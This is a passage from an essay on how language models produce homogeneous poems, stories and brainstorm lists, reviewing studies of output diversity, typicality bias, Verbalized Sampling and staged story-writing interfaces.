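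Users may keep different poems from a fixed list, but they have all read the same three, an effect the 0.38 doesn't measure. This hardly matters for a birthday card, but it matters more to someone who reads the list for ideas and then writes her own poem.

### Mixed tastes, weak poems and changed minds

Most people who hope for a joke would still get some value from a good haiku. If a poem of the wrong kind is worth 0.6 instead of 0, always writing comic rhyme scores 0.80, one proportional draw 0.75, and steering 0.91. The list still scores 0.90 when the reading penalty is low, so steering moves slightly ahead. Because people gain less from a choice when they are more flexible, the list now beats a single comic rhyme only if the reading penalty is below 0.10, down from 0.25.

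For each of 50 open-ended queries, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and they collected 25 judgments on each of ten pairs of responses. People often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs the votes spread almost evenly over all the options, including a weak preference. Yet different responses often had similar average ratings. This pattern fits a population with varied tastes, and it means the favourite among several good responses may be only barely ahead.

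Automated scorers are unreliable for such small differences. Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. Agreement was lower for responses of similar quality and for those that raters disagreed about. Part of that drop is probably statistical, because a correlation shrinks when the scores cover a narrower range, even if the scorer is equally accurate. Still, a developer who uses such a scorer to pick one poem may choose one that people like no better than the alternatives.

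The illustration also assumes that every poem is good of its kind. Suppose that a poem of the right kind succeeds with probability g, independently of the others. The list of three kinds gives each user one chance of success. Replacing the haiku with a second comic rhyme would help comedy lovers whenever the first one failed, adding 0.5 × g × (1 − g), but it would lose the 0.2 × g that came from haiku lovers. The replacement is worthwhile if g is below 0.6. If g is below about 0.23, a third comic rhyme should replace the free verse too. A good list from an unreliable model should therefore contain several attempts at the popular kinds, even though this makes it a worse Overton set.

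Finally, people may change their minds when they see a poem. A grandchild who would have asked for something funny might read the lines about the iron and prefer those. Suppose one user in five would switch after seeing all three kinds, and the model's steering mistakes are split equally between the other two kinds. Judged by what users would choose after seeing all three, the score for steering drops from 0.85 to about 0.68, while the list stays at 0.90.

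This may not be the right way to judge. The grandchild who asked for a joke, got one and liked it has no complaint, even if she would have preferred a poem she never saw. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and so are the estimates of how much effort it takes to read and to answer questions. The illustration is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a target.

### The argument from sameness across users

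In the illustration, a user who is happy with her comic rhyme doesn't care how many other people received one. Some researchers think that society should care. Their argument has four premises:

1. People who make similar requests receive similar pieces, even from different models.
2. The similarity carries over into what people write, send and publish.
3. Readers as a group lose something when that writing becomes more alike.
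4. Each user benefits from the piece that suits her and bears almost none of the readers' loss, so she has no reason to accept a worse piece for the sake of variety.

If all four claims are true, sameness is harmful but no single user has reason to prevent it, and only someone who influences many responses, such as a developer, can do much about it. The evidence is strongest for the claim that the models' outputs are similar and weakest for the claim that readers lose something as a result.

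### Do different models give similar answers?

If users of different models received very different poems, competition between companies would provide variety even if each model repeated itself. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this possibility with three standard creativity tests. Two of these, the Alternative Uses Test and the Divergent Association Task, are like the rope and noun tasks in Yang and colleagues' study, except that the first uses five everyday objects, such as a fork, instead of a rope. In the third, Forward Flow, participants started from a word such as "candle" and repeatedly wrote the next word that came to mind. They mainly compared 102 people with seven models, each from a different developer.

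For each test, Wenger and Kenett scored how original each answer was. They then measured the average distance in meaning between different participants' answers, where 0 means the answers are the same.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
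| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as people when judged one at a time, but their answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. Differences in format don't seem to explain the gap. It remained when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses (0.708 for models against 0.850 for people), and everyone gives the same number of words in the Divergent Association Task.

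Switching to another company's model would have made little difference. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441 on a longer version of the uses test, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers. Instructions helped more. Telling the models to be bold and original, with a promised reward of $200 for the top score, increased the distance on the five-object test from 0.459 to 0.576. Even telling them to be bland and unoriginal increased it to 0.492. Neither instruction brought the models close to the human figure of 0.738.

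The study has since appeared in *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). It has the advantage of comparing models with humans, but listing uses for a fork is a very different task from writing a poem.

Jiang and colleagues used requests closer to ordinary use. They sent 100 real queries to more than 70 models and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a line of phone cases. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though they share a developer.

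They also took the 50 most similar responses to each query and counted how many different models had written them. The average was about eight out of 25. The count would be 1 if the models' responses were completely separate, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models did not differ at all. The result is some way from both extremes, and nobody knows what count to expect from 25 independent human writers.

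The similarity scores have the same problem. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, different ideas in answer to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of the range Jiang and colleagues reported for different models. Some excess similarity remains, since pairs of responses from a single model scored above 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

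Neither study includes human answers to the same queries. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may partly be reflecting a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett's results and the gaps in coverage that Yang and colleagues found make it likely that models' answers are less varied than people's, but the size of the difference is unknown for poems.

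### Has this improved in newer models?

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025, but the problem appears to persist in newer ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on metaphors about twelve topics. The average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had reported. Time was one of the least varied topics, so the example of time as a river makes the problem look worse than it is for metaphors in general.

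In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the uses test, with ten objects, and the 100 everyday queries from Jiang and colleagues to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared models from different companies within each of nine release periods. From the earliest period to the latest, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the everyday queries. To check that no single model was responsible, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time.

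The decline on the uses test is large, but response length may explain it. The researchers treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so if newer models write longer lists, the lists will overlap more even if the models' ideas haven't changed. Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and list response length among the things still to check. They also collected only one response per prompt from each model, and the earliest periods contain few models. The safest conclusion is that newer models show no sign of becoming more varied. The claim that they are becoming steadily more alike needs better evidence, especially for everyday requests.

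### Does the sameness reach what people write?

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, studied what happens when people use a model only for ideas and write the text themselves. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers could get ideas from GPT-4.

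Access to one idea raised the stories' novelty scores by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Scores for usefulness, which covered qualities such as suitability for the audience and the chance of publication, rose by 3.7% with one idea and 9.0% with five. Writers who did poorly on a test of naming unrelated words gained the most. Readers rated these writers' stories up to 26.6% better written when the writers had access to five ideas, while the most creative writers gained little.

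The stories with AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These changes are small on a 100-point scale, but the scores for stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Nobody tested whether someone reading many of the stories would notice the difference.

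The group offered five ideas is the closest this literature comes to a test of an Overton list, and its results are encouraging for individual writers but less so for variety between them. The list wasn't very good, though, because the ideas all came from the same short prompt, which didn't ask for different kinds of story, and the writers requested only 2.55 of them on average. A deliberately varied list might have led to more variety between writers.

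In a later experiment, reported in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction when the AI did more of the creative work. Each story also mixed more genres, with an average of 4.07 in the group with the most AI involvement and 3.45 in the group without AI. A reader could find such a story richer than one based on the writer's own life, but a collection of them might be less surprising. This change could do a lot of harm to a birthday poem, because only the grandchild can supply the detail of the wet finger on the iron.

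### Who loses from it, and who could prevent it?

Similarity between birthday cards hardly matters, because each recipient sees only one. It matters more to readers who see many pieces together, such as an editor reading submissions or a teacher reading thirty poems on one theme. Even then, some similarity is welcome. People enjoy limericks partly because they know what is coming in the last line.

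A quality gain could also outweigh the loss. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for herself and all end up worse off. Whether it is one depends on numbers they didn't measure. Suppose 100 writers can each raise the value of their own story by 5 points by using AI ideas, but each one who does lowers the value of every other story by 0.1 because the stories become more alike. Each writer gains by using the AI, whatever the others do. But if all 100 use it, every story gains 5 points and loses 9.9. If the loss were 0.03, every story would gain 5 points and lose about 3, and there would be no dilemma. The experiment shows that individual stories improved and became more similar, but it doesn't show that readers of the whole collection were worse off.

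The incentive to use AI may be weaker than the argument assumes. Writers in the experiment didn't rate their own stories higher when they had ideas from AI, so they may not have known that the ideas helped.

A single user can also have a reason to want variety. Two bakers on the same street don't want the same shop name, and someone entering a poetry competition doesn't want to submit the same conceit as ten other people. These users are worse off if the model gives everyone the same answer, and asking for the best answer doesn't help, because their competitors will ask for it too. They need a random draw from many good answers. If there are twenty equally good names, two bakers who each receive one at random will clash only 5% of the time. However, a baker can't check whether the model is choosing her name this way.

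The most useful reply to the argument is that variety between users need not make anyone's poem worse. A model that chooses the kind of poem at random will give some users a haiku they didn't want, but it can choose at random among equally good comic rhymes without giving a worse poem to anyone who wants comedy. If it has 200 such rhymes, two of these users will seldom get the same one. The similar average ratings that Jiang and colleagues found suggest that open-ended requests often have several equally good answers. A developer could therefore steer the model to the kind of poem each user wants and vary the poem within that kind.

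This works only if the model has enough good poems to choose from. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. A company could easily add wording like this without showing it to users. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, and the researchers didn't measure whether the metaphors got worse.

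If extra variety means worse poems, the developer must decide how much quality to give up for the benefit of readers who may not be its customers. Users judge the model by the poem they get, so a company that accepts slightly weaker poems for more variety could lose users to one that doesn't, at least until readers begin to recognise the repeated poems and users become embarrassed to send them.

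## Poems and stories

Someone who asks for a poem or a story usually wants one finished piece, so a range of options helps her only while she is choosing. For short poems, the options can be complete poems, because they are quick to read and a description would leave out most of what makes her choose one. Several full stories take too long to compare, but a story's premise fits into a sentence or two, and a reader can often tell from it whether she wants the rest. For stories, the model should therefore offer a range of premises, outlines or opening paragraphs and turn only one into a full draft. Long poems, such as hundred-line ballads, also take too long to compare in full, so a model could offer a few opening stanzas of each.

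### Original poems and pleasant poems

A set of three poems is worth reading only if the poems differ and at least one is good. West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with two post-trained versions, Meta's own and Tülu 3, on four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, they took five poems from each model and had online workers compare random pairs, judging each pair on originality, pleasantness or personal preference. They then ranked each topic's 15 poems on each criterion. The table shows how often each model wrote the winning poem.

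| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's post-trained version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One of the base model's coffee poems ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while one of Tülu's begins "Rich aroma fills the air". Workers' preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the raters whose choices shape post-training have similar preferences, this would help explain why assistants write poems like Tülu's.

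Each contest had only 60 comparisons, with each poem taking part in eight on average, so the exact winners are uncertain. Still, if all 15 poems had an equal chance of winning, the base model would win all four originality contests only about once in 81 tries. The researchers also kept sampling until they had enough four-line poems, so the results don't reflect how often the base model failed to write one.

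The base model won one of the four preference contests, but a contest rewards a model's best poem. The base model's typical poem did badly, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. A post-trained model is therefore safer for a user who gets a single poem, while a user who chooses from several has more to gain from an uneven model because she can ignore the failures. Few people use base models directly, so it matters in practice whether a post-trained model can produce a similar spread.

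### Asking for several poems with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it can, if the prompt asks for it in the right way. They blame much of the sameness on typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour familiar text. Suppose the reward in training equals a poem's real merit plus α log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the base model's probability of writing poem y for request x, and α is the strength of the bias. Among equally good poems, the trained model's probabilities then become proportional to

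π(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. If α is above zero, then γ is above 1, so common poems become more common and rare ones rarer. For example, suppose only three poems were possible, all equally good, and the base model wrote them 70%, 25% and 5% of the time. With γ = 2, the shares would become about 88%, 11% and 0.5%. With γ = 4, the most common poem would take 98%.

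To test for the bias, the researchers checked whether the more typical reply got a higher helpfulness rating in 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. It tended to, and they estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. This is decent evidence of a general bias, but correctness is a poor measure of a poem's merit. Raters might also have had good reasons to prefer some of the typical replies.

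Their remedy, Verbalized Sampling, requires no training:

1. The user or developer adds an instruction to write five possible responses, each with a text and a probability. The request itself stays the same.
2. The instruction tells the model to sample either from the full distribution of responses or only from its tails, for example from responses with a probability below 0.10.
3. The model writes all five responses and their probabilities in one reply.
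4. The software shows the user the whole set or picks one response at random, with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities. If it needs more than five, it sends the request again.

For a very short poem about rain, three of the five might be:

> **0.46**  
> Soft rain is falling on the town tonight,  
> And every window holds a little light.

> **0.17**  
> My umbrella has died with its ribs in the air.  
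> It is survived by my hat and my hair.

> **0.04**  
> They called off the match. In the goalmouth  
> the keeper's two footprints, full to the brim.

A plain request would mostly produce poems like the one about the windows. The numbers can't be literal probabilities, because any particular poem has a probability close to zero. At best, they roughly indicate how typical each kind of poem is. Asking for a "confidence" or a percentage also increased variety, which suggests that the exact meaning of the number matters little.

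Zhang and colleagues argue that this effect occurs because each kind of prompt has its own most typical answer. The typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one very familiar joke. When the prompt asks for five jokes with probabilities, a typical answer has to contain different jokes, and it can approximate the spread that the base model learned. Meister and colleagues' survey experiments also found that models describe a distribution better than they sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states the same problem in its title. Asking for a simple list also helps. When West and Potts asked for one random number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, but when asked for ten numbers in a row, the models spread their choices much more evenly.

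### What the method gains and loses

The main tests covered ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, all more than a year old. The models continued poems and stories and wrote jokes on set topics. Each task had 100 prompts, with 30 samples per prompt. Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, according to an automatic measure of difference in meaning. The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as the smaller ones.

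People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieves nearly all of the gain. The probabilities add more for poems and stories, but a poem score of 2.39 is still closer to "somewhat similar" than to "somewhat dissimilar", so three poems from this method will often be less varied than they seem.

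People rated only how different the poems were, though readers could easily take the 25.7% gain in "human evaluation scores" reported in the paper's introduction to mean that people thought the poems were better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated quality, and its scores were somewhat lower for the standard version of the method, though the drop was smaller in larger models. Two other versions, one in which the model reasons before writing and one that spreads the request over several turns, raised quality in the larger models. Quality fell when the model had to write too many candidates in one reply. Without human ratings of quality, we don't know whether users would prefer the best poem in such a set to the single poem they would otherwise get.

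The advantage of Verbalized Sampling over a plain list is also in doubt for other tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the known answers with the plain request and 68.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Most of that gap seems to come from putting the instruction in the system prompt, where the plain request also covered only 68.1%. These questions don't test whether poems differ in tone or form, so the human ratings above remain the better guide to poetry.

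The Tülu 3 models provide the most useful result for West and Potts' problem. On the poem task, the base model scored 45.4% for variety. After training on human preferences, the model scored 10.8% when asked directly and around 30% with Verbalized Sampling. The trained model could therefore still produce much of the lost variety, but not necessarily the lost originality, since five conventional poems can differ from one another.

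When a user asks for a short poem and gives little guidance, this method works well with a set of three whole poems. The model can generate five and, of those that meet the quality floor, show the three that differ most. If the user asks for a limerick about her uncle's allotment, she has already made most of the choices, and one limerick is usually enough.

### The same plot in different words

The method also changes how stories begin. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the opening words "Without a goodbye," and in all three of their examples from direct prompting, a woman named Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. (*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists Elara as a typical name for Google's Gemma models.) With Verbalized Sampling, the three examples were about a friend who announces his move to Patagonia by email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses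 behind his turntables. A user could choose among these after reading one sentence of each.

Differences in wording can hide the repetition in longer stories. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 most of a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman told him to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. A bakery was a landmark in 16. Each reply reads well enough alone, and many have few phrases in common.

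To measure this kind of repetition, the researchers cut a story into short segments. From every earlier point in the story, they had a model write 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 checked how many contained a similar plot element. If pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from point j that contain the element in segment i, the segment's score is

SGᵢ = −Σ λʲ log pᵢⱼ / Σ λʲ, summed over j = 1 to i − 1, with λ = 0.9.

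An element that appears in every continuation scores 0. The weights penalize a segment more if the model could already have produced it near the start. In one human-written story, the residents of an apartment block all find notes under their doors that read "DUCK!" The chatter in the corridor scored 3.00, and the ending, in which the last neighbour holds up a note reading "Goose", scored 13.82.

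Researchers scored Reddit stories and plot summaries of television episodes against stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote from the same prompts. The human stories scored much higher. When GPT-4 wrote the alternative continuations for Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 on the television plots and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, while the gap between human and Llama 3 stories was more than 6. The two models therefore shared many plots. The scores of the models' stories also fell more sharply after a surprising moment than those of the human stories, which the researchers link to rushed endings.

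The comparison favours people because it measures how well a model predicts each story. A human plot could be a cliché among Reddit writers and still score well if models seldom use it. Nobody compared the human stories with 20 other human continuations. Still, across 159 segments of Llama 3's stories, the score had a correlation of 0.55 with how surprising four people found them.

A model can get variety with far less computation by starting from a better premise than by selecting for surprise as it writes. Rewording the instructions in 20 ways barely changed the scores. The story idea mattered more, since prompts that led to predictable stories from GPT-4 tended to do the same for people (a correlation of 0.48). When the researchers built one story by generating 100 versions of every passage and keeping the most unusual, its score rose by 5.3 points, but it needed about 2,000 times as many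 model calls. On a stricter version of the score, it was still 6.4 points below the human story.

### Where a person's ideas survive

A premise can come from the user, the model or both. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested where a human contribution has the most lasting effect. Each story went through a chain of six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each step, and in others a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo did. In the rest, people took over one role and the model did everything else. The study included 333 participants and 427 versions of stories. Another 227 people rated creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing how the stories were written.

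Stories by the model alone were rated more creative than stories by people alone (5.10 against 4.35), but they were far more alike. The table gives the average difference in meaning between stories from the same prompt, where 0 means identical.

| What people did | Difference between stories |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 |
| Reviewed | 0.21 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 |
| Planned | 0.36 |
| Revised | 0.40 |
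| Everything | 0.53 |

Human reviewers could only give feedback, which made almost no difference to variety. People who wrote the draft had to work from the model's plan, and the model then revised what they wrote. Drafts by people and drafts from human plans were about equally varied at first, but the drafts from human plans kept more of their variety through the two revisions. Human revisers added the most variety because theirs was the last step, but their stories had the lowest average creativity of the mixed chains, 4.54.

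Li and colleagues conclude that planning is the best single role for a person because it adds variety and keeps creativity at the model's level. The gain in variety is well supported, but the claim about creativity is less certain because the final stories with a human plan also didn't differ significantly in creativity from those written entirely by people. With about 24 chains per condition, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The study also used GPT-4 Turbo, which is an old model, and stories of only a few hundred words.

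The study also found that extra rounds of revision by the model didn't reliably make its own stories more creative. When a language model coded the changes, 44% of the operations in the all-AI chains were paraphrases, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the story. Asking a model to polish its own draft may therefore take extra time and money without improving the plot.

### Laying out stories by genre and setting

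A user can't plan well without knowing the options. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early interface for this problem. In its example, a children's author types "write a story about a rabbit". The model first proposes dimensions such as plot, setting, genre and tone, with several values for each. For each story, the software picks a random value for every dimension, perhaps a mystery in a forest, and sends the combination to the model as a separate request.

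The stories appear as dots on a canvas. The author can put genre along one axis and setting along the other, and the dots move into place. As he zooms in, each dot turns into a title, then keywords, a summary and finally the full text. In the example, he finds and saves a story about a rabbit in an underwater kingdom, an idea he hadn't considered. He can also ask for more stories like one he enjoys, or add a dimension of his own.

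Fourteen professional writers tried the system for up to 25 minutes. Each prompt produced 40 texts of up to 150 words. Reading all 40 would have taken about 24 minutes, and the writers opened an average of 13.8 texts over the whole session. Ten preferred the system to ChatGPT for creative work, but several found 40 texts overwhelming, and one preferred ChatGPT because it was simple. The writers compared the two from memory, so the study shows which they enjoyed more but not whether the system improved their stories.

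The system ran on a model that is now obsolete, but showing summaries before full texts is still a good idea. However, random combinations of labels don't guarantee different stories. For example, a story about a rabbit learning to believe in itself can stay essentially the same whether it is set in a forest, under the sea or on the moon. Four premises that someone could tell apart without labels would help most users more than 40 dots.

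### A story in four stages

Suppose a user asks for "a story about two sisters who inherit a boat" and gives no other details. The model begins with four premises:

> 1. The will leaves Ruth the boat and Dilys the engine. They haven't spoken for six years.
> 2. Their father sold the boat twice before he died. Both buyers bring a trailer to the funeral.
> 3. The sisters can't pay the harbour fees, so they decide to steal their own boat. Neither of them can sail.
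> 4. The story is their mother's logbook. It puts her at sea on days when she said she was at work.

Each one has a different plot, so the user isn't choosing between warm, funny and spooky versions of the same reconciliation. None of them reveals the ending. She replies, "The first, but they don't make up." This small correction matters because, without it, a model may well have them reconcile by the end.

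The model then writes only an opening, to check the voice:

> Ruth got the boat. I got the engine, which was in the boat. The solicitor asked if we had any questions, and I had about forty.

She answers that it is too jokey for someone who has just lost her father, and the model tries again:

> Ruth got the boat. I got the engine. The solicitor lent us his pen to sign with, and we passed it back and forth without touching hands.

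That is right, and the model writes the whole story from there. These are rough estimates of the cost:

| Stage | What the user does | Her time | Words from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Reads four | 20 seconds | 80 |
| Choice | Picks one and changes the ending | 30 seconds | 0 |
| Correction | Reads two openings and comments on one | 40 seconds | 50 |
| Draft | Reads the story | 8 minutes | 2,000 |

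She spends 90 seconds before the draft begins, and the model writes about 130 extra words. Three complete stories would total 6,000 words and take her 24 minutes to read. The stages are worthwhile compared with writing one story straight away if they prevent about one wasted eight-minute draft in every five requests. However, she has to answer twice before she gets any story, and some users will give up.

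The stages don't automatically make stories differ between users. Users who pick one of the model's premises contribute less than the participants in Li and colleagues' study, who wrote plans. If everyone who asks about two sisters and a boat sees the same four premises, their stories will fall into four groups of similar stories. The model should therefore vary the premises between users and make it easy to change a premise or reject all four. The user's own addition, here the missing reconciliation, is the part that other users' stories are unlikely to share.

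### When the stages get in the way

A parent types "bedtime story, she's four, likes diggers" with the child already under the covers. Four premises would be absurd. The model should start at once:

> Neil was the smallest digger on the site, and Neil did not like mud.

The parent will read the story aloud without checking it first, so it should be short and calm, with no unpleasant surprises. If the story isn't quite what the child wants, it matters little, because she will interrupt with corrections ("he needs a cat") that the parent can pass on to the model. Originality matters less than it does to an adult reader, since many children ask for the same story every night.

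The model can still avoid giving every family the same digger story. It could write several premises without showing them, pick one at random from those that suit a four-year-old, and write only that story. This requires a little extra text and a short delay, but it gives some of the variety of a distributional model without asking the parent to do anything.

The novelist who pastes in two chapters has already fixed the voice, so the model needn't offer her openings in different tones. If her notes say what happens in the next chapter, the model should write one draft. If they stop where the narrator finds the letter, a range of possible events could be useful, with one line for each: he burns it, he answers it in his brother's name, or he puts it back and says nothing for a year. She should also make the final revision herself. Human revision lowered the average creativity rating in Li and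 colleagues' study, but a crowd's rating is a weak reason to let a model smooth out her sentences when she wants the chapter to sound like her.

"Write me something, anything you like" comes from a user who has declined to choose. A list of premises hands the decision back to her. The model should commit to one piece, and it has permission to be odd:

> LIFT OUT OF ORDER.  
> Under it, in biro, *since May*.  
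> Under that, in pencil, *since April*.  
> On the sixth floor, Mrs Okafor lowers a basket.

When a user asks for "anything", a poem or a very short story is a better guess than 2,000 words, because she hasn't agreed to spend eight minutes reading. She may not care for it, but she has lost only a few seconds. The main danger is that the model will give its most common answer, so hidden premises and a random choice are especially useful here.

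### The case for one committed piece

A single piece is defensible even when the user has time to choose, because premises are a poor guide to some of the best stories. "A married man has an affair on holiday and finds that he can't forget the woman" would lose to the sisters who steal their own boat, but it describes Chekhov's "The Lady with the Dog". Choosing between summaries favours stories with a clever idea over stories that depend on how they are told. If models always offered premises, users would probably get more twists and fewer quiet stories.

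A user might also enjoy a finished piece that she wouldn't have picked from a list of ideas, such as a poem about a broken lift. Her comments on a whole draft are often more precise because she can point to the line that bothers her. A model may also write each piece less well when it writes several in one reply, as the quality scores for the standard version of Verbalized Sampling suggest.

Someone who asks a friend for a story doesn't expect a list of questions. She partly wants the friend to decide what story to tell, and a model that always presents options leaves that decision to her.

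These arguments are strongest for poems and very short stories, where the user can read the result and ask for another in less time than it takes to discuss a plan. They are weaker for a long story, because a wrong guess about the premise wastes most of the reading. They also assume that the model guesses well. If everyone who leaves the choice to the model gets Elara and the cold side of the bed, users lose the range of options and gain little from the model's committing to one piece. A model that delivers a single piece therefore needs variety in its hidden choices more than one that shows its options, since the user can't see what it passed over.

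## Brainstorms

A user who asks for twenty bakery names wants a range of options and expects to discard nearly all of them. She can reject a bad name in about a second, so far more failures are acceptable in a brainstorm than in response to a request for a birthday poem, as long as the list contains something she wants to use.

A long list may still offer very little choice. A model might plausibly give her these twenty names:

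> Flour Power, Knead to Know, Rise and Dine, Bake My Day, Loafing Around, Dough Re Mi, Bun Intended, The Golden Crust, The Rustic Loaf, The Copper Whisk, The Humble Crumb, The Warm Hearth, The Honest Oven, The Little Rolling Pin, Flour & Salt, Butter & Rye, Wheat & Honey, Crumb & Co., Oak & Ember, Sugar & Stone

They come in only three kinds: puns, kitchen words with "The" and an adjective, and pairs with an ampersand. A baker who dislikes all three kinds has nothing to choose from, and twenty more of the same wouldn't help her. Six names can cover more ground:

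> Quarter to Five, Opposite the Vet, Agnes, Nothing Sliced, Magpie, The Old Ticket Office

The six names refer to the hour when the ovens go on, a location, a person, a house rule, a bird and the building's former use. But if the model gives the same six to everyone who types the same request, a hundred bakers will see only six names in total. A model could also give one baker twenty puns and the next twenty bird names, in which case the lists would differ a lot but each would be dull. A baker benefits from variety within her own list, and also from variety between lists, which helps her avoid a name that somebody else has chosen.

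### One person's list and everyone's lists

An early study found this difference. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice for artists who are stuck. Each of the 36 participants produced ideas that were about equally similar to one another with either tool, but ideas from different participants were more alike when they used ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also came up with more ideas, in more detail, but felt less responsible for them. The study was small, and the chatbot of early 2024 is long out of date.

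In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) looked only at how much ideas varied between people. They reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung, who had asked people for gift ideas, toys made from everyday objects and new uses for household items. Each person submitted one idea, and raters found the ideas more creative on average when people had used ChatGPT. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced that gain from the original data, which came from GPT-3.5.

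The pool of ideas was nevertheless narrower. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. When the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, 94% of their ideas shared concepts with others, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people working without AI was unique. The 45 comparisons come from only five experiments, so they aren't independent. In *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that many users typed similar prompts, which may also have contributed to the sameness.

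Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured both sorts of variety with current models. They asked 99 people, and a model in 99 separate sessions, to each come up with ten fitness products, one after another. A language model then labeled every idea with one of nine fitness goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, which makes 28 categories and 810 possible combinations. For example, a portable dumbbell set for holidays was labeled as strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

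Variety between lists is the number of categories among the first ideas from ten lists. Variety within a list is how quickly the list adds new categories, with a maximum of three per idea. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest of the three models tested. The "draft and revise" prompt asks for short titles, then for bolder and more distinct titles, and finally for full ideas.

| Who wrote the lists | Combinations in all 99 lists | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
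|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.29 | 1.02 |
| Model, plain request | 68 | 4.22 | 0.99 |
| Model, draft and revise | 144 | 8.25 | 1.41 |
| Model as fitness entrepreneurs | 172 | 12.99 | 0.82 |
| Model as ordinary people | 198 | 13.05 | 0.82 |
| Model as ordinary people, draft and revise | 263 | 15.10 | 1.22 |

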